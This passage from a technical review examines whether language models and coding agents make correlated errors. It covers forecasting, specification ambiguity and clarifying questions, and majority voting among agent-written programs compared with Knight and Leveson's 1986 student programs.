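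Some models might have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation was still 0.78. Spiro compares this with the typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

A correlation between two forecasters' errors is hard to interpret because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. When an event happens, every forecast below 100 per cent has a negative error, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0 has a positive one. Two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, even if their reasons were different.

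Here is a less extreme case. Suppose that half of the events happen. Two forecasters give an average probability of 0.65 to events that happen and 0.35 to events that don't. Around these averages, each forecaster's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other's. Each error then has two parts:

- a shared part, which is −0.35 if the event happens and +0.35 if it doesn't, and has variance 0.1225
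- a private part, with variance 0.04

The two forecasters' average squared error, called the Brier score, is 0.1625, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1225/0.1625, or 0.75. Spiro's three models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183. So two forecasters whose answers vary independently once the outcome is fixed can nearly match both the accuracy and the correlation that Spiro observed.

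The correlation of 0.771 is only weak evidence that the three models don't reason independently, though it would be surprising if they did. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the effect of the shared outcome. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 0.07 and 0.14 on average. These averages don't affect the correlation, so they are separate evidence of a shared fault.

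The claim that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is unsupported. The comparison would be fair if human errors on the same questions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, but Spiro takes that range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. A correlation that low would be odd if people's errors on yes-or-no events also included the outcome. The two forecasters in the example could have the same Brier score and a correlation of 0.2 only if most of their forecasts were close to 0 or 1. The human range therefore probably describes a different kind of question or error.

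The résumé experiment has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error as its score minus a human score, and the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But they subtracted the same human score from every model's score, so if the human scored an applicant too harshly, all 20 models appear too generous. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because an error there is a wrong answer.

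### When every model is wrong

All the measures so far compare two models at a time. A series of checks lets a fault through only when every checker misses it, and Chen shows that pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often that happens.

For example, suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the three models' errors are independent, all three are wrong on 12.5 per cent of questions. If the number of wrong models on each question is always zero or two, the three are never all wrong. If it is always one or three, they are all wrong on 25 per cent.

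Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 missed 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would miss 2.1 per cent. With so few problems, the true share could lie between 3.0 and 8.1 per cent, and an error in a reference answer would also count as a joint failure. Still, a team that relied on the pairwise figures would probably have underestimated how often all of its models fail together.

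Multiple-choice questions hide most joint failures in a large group of models, because some model will usually guess correctly. If twenty models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong on only 0.3 per cent of questions. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the answer options, every model was wrong on 12.7 per cent of them. Models writing code also have no options to guess from, and every model failed on 7.9 per cent of programming tasks. The leaderboard studies may therefore understate how often a whole group of models fails on the same piece of software.

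### Predicting shared failure from ordinary text

A team choosing one model to write code and another to review it may want to know how alike the models' errors are without grading thousands of answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to predict this similarity from text the models write on unrelated topics. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file compressor to compare the responses.

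A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If text y has many patterns in common with text x, then compressing the two joined together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With C for compressed length, the distance between them is:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is close to 0 when one text adds almost nothing to the other and close to 1 when they have almost no patterns in common. But two texts can also differ just because one uses certain characters more often. So Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the characters in each response, which keeps the number of each character but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They then used a regression to subtract the part of the original distances that the shuffled texts could explain. The remaining part reflects differences in how the models arrange their text.

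They then measured shared failure between pairs of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. As in Kim and colleagues' appendix, they took the questions that at least one model in the pair got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the share expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose the wrong answers to each question. This addresses the main weakness of comparing models with random choice. Shared failure was still above chance on average, even though the models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6.

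Models whose text differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and the responses' similarity in meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets. Excess shared failure was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself, with shared failure at 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

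The relationship between model distance and shared failure is weak, with a correlation of −0.216 that accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in ranks. Tieman and Markou give a 95 per cent interval of −0.309 to −0.122, but this reflects differences between the ten question sets, not the choice of models. When they resampled the models, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten sets. Without the shuffling step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure instead of less. They didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a system more reliable, or whether the measure works for agents that use tools.

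### Why models err alike

The reason models fail together matters for the comparison with human teams. If some questions are hard for anyone, human colleagues would fail together on them too. But if the cause is something that models share and people don't, such as training, replacing four people with four agents adds a new source of joint failure. Isolating a cause would require training models that differ in only one respect. None of these studies did that, although some of their comparisons offer hints.

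Overlapping training data is perhaps the most natural explanation for the models' similar errors. Spiro suggests this, as well as similar post-training and architecture, but does not try to separate their effects. Spiro also proposes that the models learned their biases from people. On questions from before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be most biased on the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87). But this rests on only five topics, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

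Companies can also train a model on another model's output, which would pass on the other model's mistakes. Difficult questions alone can't easily explain the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, but the errors don't show whether one model learned from the other or both came from a common source. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce the effect of such links between models, but this doesn't work if one company trains its model on another's output.

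There is more direct evidence about post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found that κ between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 before post-training and 0.17 afterwards. Across all the models they studied, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among post-trained models. They suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. But post-training may also change κ by changing how confident a model is, without changing its first choices.

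Goel and colleagues also tested a version of Falcon3 that uses a design called Mamba instead of the transformer, which nearly all language models use. The two Falcon models resembled each other more closely than the Mamba version resembled Llama or Mistral, an open model of similar size. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and training. However, after post-training, the Mamba version had a κ of 0.07 with Llama, compared with 0.17 for the transformer version. The design could have caused that difference, but it is impossible to tell without knowing whether the two Falcon models had the same training data.

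Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the trend by sorting questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they rejected difficulty as the main reason. But they defined difficulty by the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false statement from the same web pages, the question would count as hard even if most people could answer it. Separating difficulty from errors learned from shared sources would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models, such as how often people get each question wrong.

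## Specification: misreadings that every later role inherits

The models in these comparisons mostly answered questions that someone else had written and that already had a known correct answer. In a software project, the specifier has to write the question, by asking people what they want and getting them to settle any conflicts. For example, the shop's owner might want a generous returns policy and the accountant a strict one, and the specifier would need a decision from them before writing anything about thirty days.

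Coders, testers and reviewers can catch each other's departures from the specification because they can all read it. The specifier has no comparable reference, since what the owner wants may exist only in the owner's head.

### One sentence, two intentions

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of whole numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could keep the first copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 5.

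Suppose the shop keeps a list of customer numbers, with one entry per order. The owner wants to send a voucher to everyone who has ordered exactly once, and the specifier writes, "Remove duplicate occurrences from the list and send a voucher to each remaining customer." The coder keeps the first copy of each number. The tester, working in a fresh context without the code, reads the sentence the same way and writes a test in which 7, 7, 8 must become 7, 8. It also tries an empty list and a list without repeats, and every test passes. The reviewer confirms that the code removes duplicates and approves it. Customers 2 and 4, who have each ordered twice, receive vouchers the owner didn't mean to send them.

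More agents would not have helped, even if some had noticed both readings. If nothing in an agent's context indicates which reading the owner intended, the agent will act with the same probabilities whichever one it was. So a team that approves this program 99 per cent of the time when it is right will approve it just as often when it is wrong.

This limits what any team can achieve from the text alone. Suppose that, of the owners who would accept this sentence, 70 per cent want the first copy kept and 30 per cent want only the customers with a single order. A team that always chooses the more common reading would be right 70 per cent of the time, which is the best a team of any size can do without more information. Asking the owner one question would prevent the errors in the other 30 per cent of cases.

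The ceiling applies only if the intention is missing from everything the agents can see. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered task descriptions by using vaguer words, removing a requirement or adding typos. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and LiveCodeBench, whose longer descriptions include constraints and worked examples. On HumanEval, the changes fixed 40 programs for every 100 they broke. On LiveCodeBench, they fixed 99 for every 100 they broke, so the net effect was close to zero.

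One LiveCodeBench task asks for the smallest sum of a list of "distinct positive integers" in which no two add up to a given number. Akli and colleagues deleted the words "distinct positive", but one example still gave 18 as the smallest sum. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum, so a careful reader could work out the missing condition. Similarly, the shop's specifier could have prevented the voucher mistake by adding an example showing that 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 3.

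### Whether instances settle on the same wrong reading

The voucher example assumes that the coder and the tester share a default reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested something close to this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They took 378 small programming tasks from the MBPP collection, in versions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each of three models write ten programs per description. They counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs. Depending on the model and the type of rewriting, all ten programs were the same and wrong on between 23 and 55 per cent of tasks, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the original descriptions.

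Generating more programs per task helped only a little. Given 25 attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced at least one correct program for 52 per cent of the ambiguous tasks and 85 per cent of the originals. Where the model's usual reading differs from the intended one, nearly all its programs fail (Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function is close to 1), so a vote among them would confirm the error.

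Some of these "wrong" readings are reasonable. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, as most people probably would, but the official tests require the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis compared programs only with other programs, so the claim that a tester on the same model would share the coder's reading is an inference.

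Ambiguity can also make programs disagree more often. Yang and colleagues collected programs from five models for HumanEval tasks and counted how often two programs passed different sets of tests. This happened for 30.6 per cent of pairs when the requirement was clear and 36.5 per cent when it was ambiguous. Using several models may therefore reveal some ambiguities, but much of the disagreement occurs even when requirements are clear.

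### Whether models notice the gap and ask

An agent that noticed the gap could ask the owner. Researchers have studied this since at least *ClarifyGPT* (2023), in which GPT-4 looked for ambiguous requirements and ten human participants answered its questions. Human participants are expensive, so *ClarifyGPT* also introduced a simulated user, and the later experiments described here use simulated answers too. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) made the descriptions of HumanEval tasks ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, so that a competent coder would have to ask.

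Models are poor at judging whether a requirement is clear. Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 equal numbers of clear requirements and requirements containing an ambiguous word. It flagged 97 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous, so it must have flagged about 94 per cent of the clear ones too. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) found correlations of −0.1 to 0.55 between models' verdicts and the truth, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

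Models tend to write code even when they can ask for clarification first. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench tasks for *ClarifyCodeBench*. They told six models to ask one question at a time if a requirement was ambiguous, and otherwise to write the program. If a question matched a deleted detail, the model received the answer.

The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 when it reasoned at length first. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the deleted details. The best model asked the right question on only 30 per cent of the tasks with one gap, and no model asked both right questions on more than 8 per cent of the tasks with two. The original tasks are public, so some models may have filled a gap from memory instead of asking.

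Instructions can make a large difference to whether an agent asks for missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents real issues from software projects, either in full or as summaries with details removed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask questions, it asked none for 44 per cent of the summaries. When it was told that asking was critical to success, that figure fell to 18 per cent, and it asked unnecessary questions for 3 per cent of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, whichever instructions it was given.

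In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Working from summaries of the issues, Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent of its own. The Claude Sonnet models searched the existing code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, whereas Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user may not know.

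Newer agents ask much better questions when their instructions call for it. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance website Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, without limit. It then had to write the software without further contact, and the task counted as passed only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 63.

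For two weaker models, Li and colleagues also measured success without any questions and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

| | No contact with client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions raised performance from near-total failure to moderate success. But GPT-5.6 Luna still failed a quarter of the tasks when given complete requirements, and another 26 per cent of them when it had to discover the requirements itself. For both models, imperfect specification therefore caused about as many failures as imperfect coding.

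### Specifications that models write

The specifier must ask good questions and also write down what the client's answers mean. Li and colleagues tested the second skill by starting a separate run of each agent from the transcript of its conversation with the client and asking it what the software should do. The test had 512 questions, about five per task, and the answers together amount to a specification. A judge model gave full marks for a correct answer and half marks for a partially correct one. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 per cent, and the lowest score was 71.8 per cent.

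The agents also got some requirements wrong after the client had fully explained them. This happened with 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the requirements that the original request had left out and the client later disclosed.

These results are rare evidence of a misreading shared by two roles. One instance explained the requirements and another wrote the code, sharing only the model, the transcript and the project files. The second instance's code met a requirement in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when the first had explained it correctly, but in only 34 to 68 per cent when the first had got it wrong. Part of this link must come from gaps in the transcript, which would mislead any reader, so the figures don't measure how much the shared weights contribute.

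Agents seem better at identifying the general purpose of a change than its details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what coding agents established before writing code with a validated list of what they needed to know. The agents did best on the intent and scope of the change. Anthropic's Claude Code covered only 54.2 per cent of the points about how the code was structured, and OpenAI's Codex covered 42.0 per cent. Codex covered 41.9 per cent of the points about what the data meant.

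Models can also improve a specification by rewording it. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, Akhond and Uddin (2025) had a model restate each task in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it or breaking it into steps. A second program discarded any version whose meaning seemed too far from the original. They report gains in coding accuracy of up to 17 per cent. In one case, the original specified "a set of strings" and the coder returned a list, but rewording the task to make that requirement more prominent led to correct code. This method can draw attention to a requirement already in the text but can't supply a missing one, and the filter would tend to reject a version that added one.

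A formal specification replaces the sentence with statements in logic, and software can then try to prove that a program satisfies them. For the voucher list, a specifier might require that every number in the output also appears in the input and that none appears twice in the output. The program that keeps first copies satisfies both conditions, but so do the program the owner wanted and one that always returns an empty list and therefore sends no vouchers.

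A third condition, that every number in the input must appear in the output, rules out the empty list, but it also rules out the program the owner wanted. The software can now prove that the wrong program meets the specification, because the formula records the specifier's misreading exactly. To write in a formal language, the specifier has to choose between readings and may ask the owner about them, but the proof doesn't show whether the choice was right.

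Engineers can find specifications that are too weak by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the specification accepts them. Li and colleagues checked their acceptance tests this way. For each of the 100 tasks, they wrote a program that broke one requirement, and the tests rejected all of these programs. This suggests that the tests enforce the requirements they tried, but the method would not reveal a requirement that misstated what the client wanted.

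Li and colleagues' own method has this weakness. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from real conversations between clients and freelancers, and those requirements determined the simulated client's answers, the questions and the tests. If Astra misread a client, all three would contain the same error, and Astra might also score well by repeating that error. Two human reviewers checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent with one another.

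### How much of the role agents can take over

People also leave things out of specifications. In the conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients revealed important requirements after their initial request. On average, 69 per cent of these emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later, when a freelancer might already have started work. Richter and Papadakis list twelve of the original, human-written MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, even though researchers widely treat the set as well specified.

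These figures show that human clients and task writers omit things, but not how often a competent human specifier would fail to recover them. Li and colleagues did not give their 100 tasks to human freelancers. Comparing the agents with freelancers would also need care, because freelancers can keep asking questions while they work, which the agents could not do. On the other hand, the simulated client knew every requirement from the start, and another instance of the same model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent received it. A real client may be vague, or may not have considered a question until a freelancer asks.

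The evidence so far supports delegating much of the interviewing and writing to agents, at least when the client knows what they want and the agent is told to ask questions. Agents can also find facts in existing code without asking anyone. The evidence does not support relying on an agent to notice on its own that something is missing, especially when several things are.

Conflicts are even harder to delegate. When Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 self-contradictory descriptions, 25 attempts produced a correct program for only 22 per cent of tasks. In an example from Larbi and colleagues, a model given two incompatible instructions about a function's output returned both outputs. An agent could instead report a conflict, such as the shop's owner and accountant disagreeing about returns, but the shop would still have to decide which policy it wants. Someone at the shop also has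 to confirm the finished specification, because the voucher sentence doesn't show that customer 2 should get nothing.

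## Coding: do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

A coder can make mistakes even when working from a confirmed specification. Running several separately written programs and taking the majority output removes a mistake only if most of the programs handle that input correctly. In the 1980s, researchers measured how often programs written by different people failed on the same inputs, and three studies in 2026 did the same for language models. One of the 2026 studies gave agents the specification that the human programmers had used.

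### Twenty-seven programs by students

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, part of a simulated anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students spent about 48 hours each on average. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

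Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs, most of them intermediate results, differed from the corresponding output of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, while the worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

At least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. Teaching at one university can't explain the overlap, because a program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed.

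The students' programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but checked for only one of the two angles that show this (0 and 180 degrees). This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, the second always on inputs where the first failed too. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

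Programs with different faults can also fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found correlated failures among programs whose logical errors seemed unrelated, and concluded that some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. They doubted that minor changes to software development would help much. However, Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced joint failures.

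Knight and Leveson's counts also show that a majority vote among three programs would have reduced failures nineteenfold. A single program failed on 702 inputs on average. Across all 2,925 possible groups of three, at least two programs failed together on an average of only 37 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been about one.

*Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (Hatton, 1997) used the same data to argue that voting is worthwhile even though the versions' failures are correlated. The published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that diverse versions running in parallel are significantly better than even the best single programs of the time, especially where failures are expensive. The experiment alone can't show whether several versions are better than one good one, because no student had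 three times as long to write a single program.

### The same specification given to agents

Ron and colleagues gave the anti-missile specification to 23 models running in five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts in all. The agents received the specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing rounded numbers, but no hint about which method to use.

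Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. The table compares these programs with the students' programs. The students' expected joint failures are Shape of Code's estimate, and the figure for their average vote comes from Knight and Leveson's counts.

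| In a million inputs | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The average agent program was more reliable than the average student program, but a vote among three agent programs was less reliable than a vote among three student programs. This comparison is rough, because each study generated its own random inputs, and how often a fault causes a failure depends on the inputs. The students may also be a weak standard for human programmers, since programmers in later experiments had much lower error rates, as Shape of Code points out.

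Most of the agents' joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but for a flat triangle the circumcircle can be much larger.

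A circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), but their circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly answers that they don't.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is fair for two other conditions, because the specification doesn't say how to calculate an angle, and with rounded numbers the choice of method sometimes changes the answer. But whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. The coder was responsible for that mistake, although a clearer specification might have warned about flat triangles.

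### Where the gain from voting comes from

Voting cut the agents' average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387.44 to 130.99. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, most of the reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 programs.

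Many of the remaining faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 121 such pairs of programs. Sixteen programs with the same failures make 120 pairs, and two others that match each other make one more. The paper's other figures fit this pattern if the sixteen all failed on the same 419 inputs and two more programs, including the worst, failed on those and others. In that case, 18 of the 48 programs were wrong on all 419 inputs.

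A vote of three fails on these inputs if it includes at least two of the 18 programs. The number of such groups is:

C(18, 2) · 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

That is 31 per cent of the 17,296 possible groups, and they account for nearly all of the average of 130.99. In 4,131 of these groups, two faulty programs outvote a third that failed on none of the million inputs.

Without the agents' worst program, failures would average 173 per program and 123 per vote of three, a reduction of only 29 per cent. One bad program also accounted for half of the students' failures, but without it voting would still cut their average from 358 per program to at most 41 per vote, a reduction of at least 88 per cent. The agents wrote better programs, but voting helped them much less because their remaining mistakes were so similar.

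More testing could have removed the agents' worst program with less effort than voting did. A program that fails on about 1 per cent of inputs has a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. One that fails on 419 inputs in a million would still pass 1,000 tests about two-thirds of the time, so running 1,000 random tests would do little to catch the circle fault.

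Adding programs to the vote would reduce failures slowly. A vote among five would fail on about 111 inputs on average. A vote among all 48 would fail on none, because 30 of them handle the 419 inputs correctly.

Choosing a better coder would have worked at least as well as voting, since all 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests handled the million inputs without a failure. But a team couldn't have known this in advance. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of product, model and language only once, so another run might have produced a faulty Codex program.

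### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

The circle fault arose from one specification, and another task might not mislead so many coders. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote programs in five languages from three prompts, one asking simply for a solution, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination gave 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

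Two programs were compared by counting the tests that both failed. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and the other fails Fⱼ, independent failures would overlap on FᵢFⱼ/T tests on average. The score is the observed overlap minus this number, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average if they failed independently. If they fail the same three, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7, or 3.

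Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72 per cent did on edge cases.

The size of this difference is uncertain, because the score also rises with the number of tests. Two programs that fail the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, which gives 3 for ten tests but about 4.5 for twenty-one. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about twenty-one edge cases, so the edge-case score would have been higher even if the correlation had been the same. With more tests, a correlation of a given size is also more likely to reach statistical significance.

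#### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated votes among groups of three and five programs. They counted a vote as correct only if its result passed every test for the problem. They define redundancy effectiveness as the vote's improvement over the group's average member, divided by what that improvement would have been if the programs had failed independently.

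Suppose one of three programs is correct and the other two fail the same 3 of 30 tests. A program picked at random is fully correct one time in three. If the two faulty programs failed independently, both would fail a given test with probability 0.01, and the vote would pass all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, which is 41 percentage points better than picking at random. Because they fail the same tests, the two faulty programs form the majority on those three tests and the vote is never fully correct, which is 33 points worse than picking at random.

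Across all the problems, the share of fully correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with voting among three programs and 0.91 with five. Effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that voting achieved, was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. It was 0.27 when all three programs came from the same model.

No pair of models beat the best single model. Votes that combined programs from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were fully correct 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-OSS alone. When three programs are drawn from two models, two always come from the same model, and if that is the weaker model, they can outvote the stronger model's program. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise engineers to measure their strongest model before paying for several versions.

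The strongest models were less likely than the weak ones to fail on the same tests as another model. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 scored 2.40. On examination questions, however, more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Weak models may share simple mistakes that strong ones avoid, which would explain the contest results. On one problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

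Programs that rarely fail on the same inputs can still share a misunderstanding of the problem. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. For one problem, which was to determine whether values on a grid connect with each other, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same underlying mistake of using general features, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Such programs can still correct each other in a vote if they fail on different inputs, even though they share a misunderstanding.

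### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A team that wants its programs to fail on different inputs can vary the model, the programming language or the prompt. The table shows the redundancy effectiveness that Nogueira and colleagues reported for votes among three programs.

| What varies | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
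| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and all 12 models did better in groups with other models than in groups of their own programs. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions. However, single-model groups were fully correct 92 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for mixed groups, because the strongest models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

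Ron and colleagues' results also suggest that changing the agent product or the programming language helps only modestly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65 per cent of those from the same product had identical failures, compared with 55 per cent of those from different products. The figures were 63 per cent for pairs in the same language and 55 per cent for pairs in different languages. The same 419 inputs caused joint failures in Pascal, Python and Rust, as one would expect if the agents had chosen the wrong circle before writing any code.

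Almeida and colleagues found a much larger effect of programming language. On one problem, they paired model-written programs so that a pair failed only when both programs did. Pairing reduced failures by a factor of about 4,800 when the programs came from a mixed pool, and about 44,400 when one was in C++ and the other in Java. The average program in this comparison failed on 1 input in 20,000, so the factor would have been 20,000 if the programs had failed independently. The C++ and Java programs therefore failed together less often than independence predicts. But this result covers one pair of languages on one problem, after Almeida and colleagues had discarded the less reliable programs. Nogueira and colleagues' smaller effect is the better guide to what a team can expect because it is an average over 224 problems.

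Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Higher temperatures produced fewer working programs. On one problem, the number fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. On two of the three problems, the working programs failed on the same inputs less often at higher temperatures, but on the third the temperature made almost no difference.

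Different-looking code is a poor sign that programs will fail on different inputs. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, Python programs were the least similar to one another as text but the most similar in which tests they failed. An engineer who picks two versions because their code looks different may find the same fault in both.

### Pairing a person's program with a model's

If people and models tend to make different mistakes, pairing one program from each may work better than pairing two from the same source. Almeida and colleagues tested this with thousands of programs that people had submitted to the UVa Online Judge, a contest website, before language models were common. They compared these with programs that 14 models wrote for the same three problems, again in 1-out-of-2 pairs.

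One of the problems, 3n+1, uses sequences that start from a whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must report the longest such sequence that starts from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, programs written by people failed about 43 per cent of the time, while those written by commercial models failed about 2.5 per cent of the time.

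The tests combined every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these combinations. So the people who failed had probably assumed that the smaller number comes first. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 3,725 of the tests were also hard, so their programs may have the same fault. If so, pairing a person with one of these models would do little to remove it.

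Almeida and colleagues compared pools of equal quality by discarding the least reliable programs until the average failure rate fell to a chosen level. The table gives the factor by which pairing the remaining programs reduced failures.

| Problem | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
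| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | not given | 100,000 |

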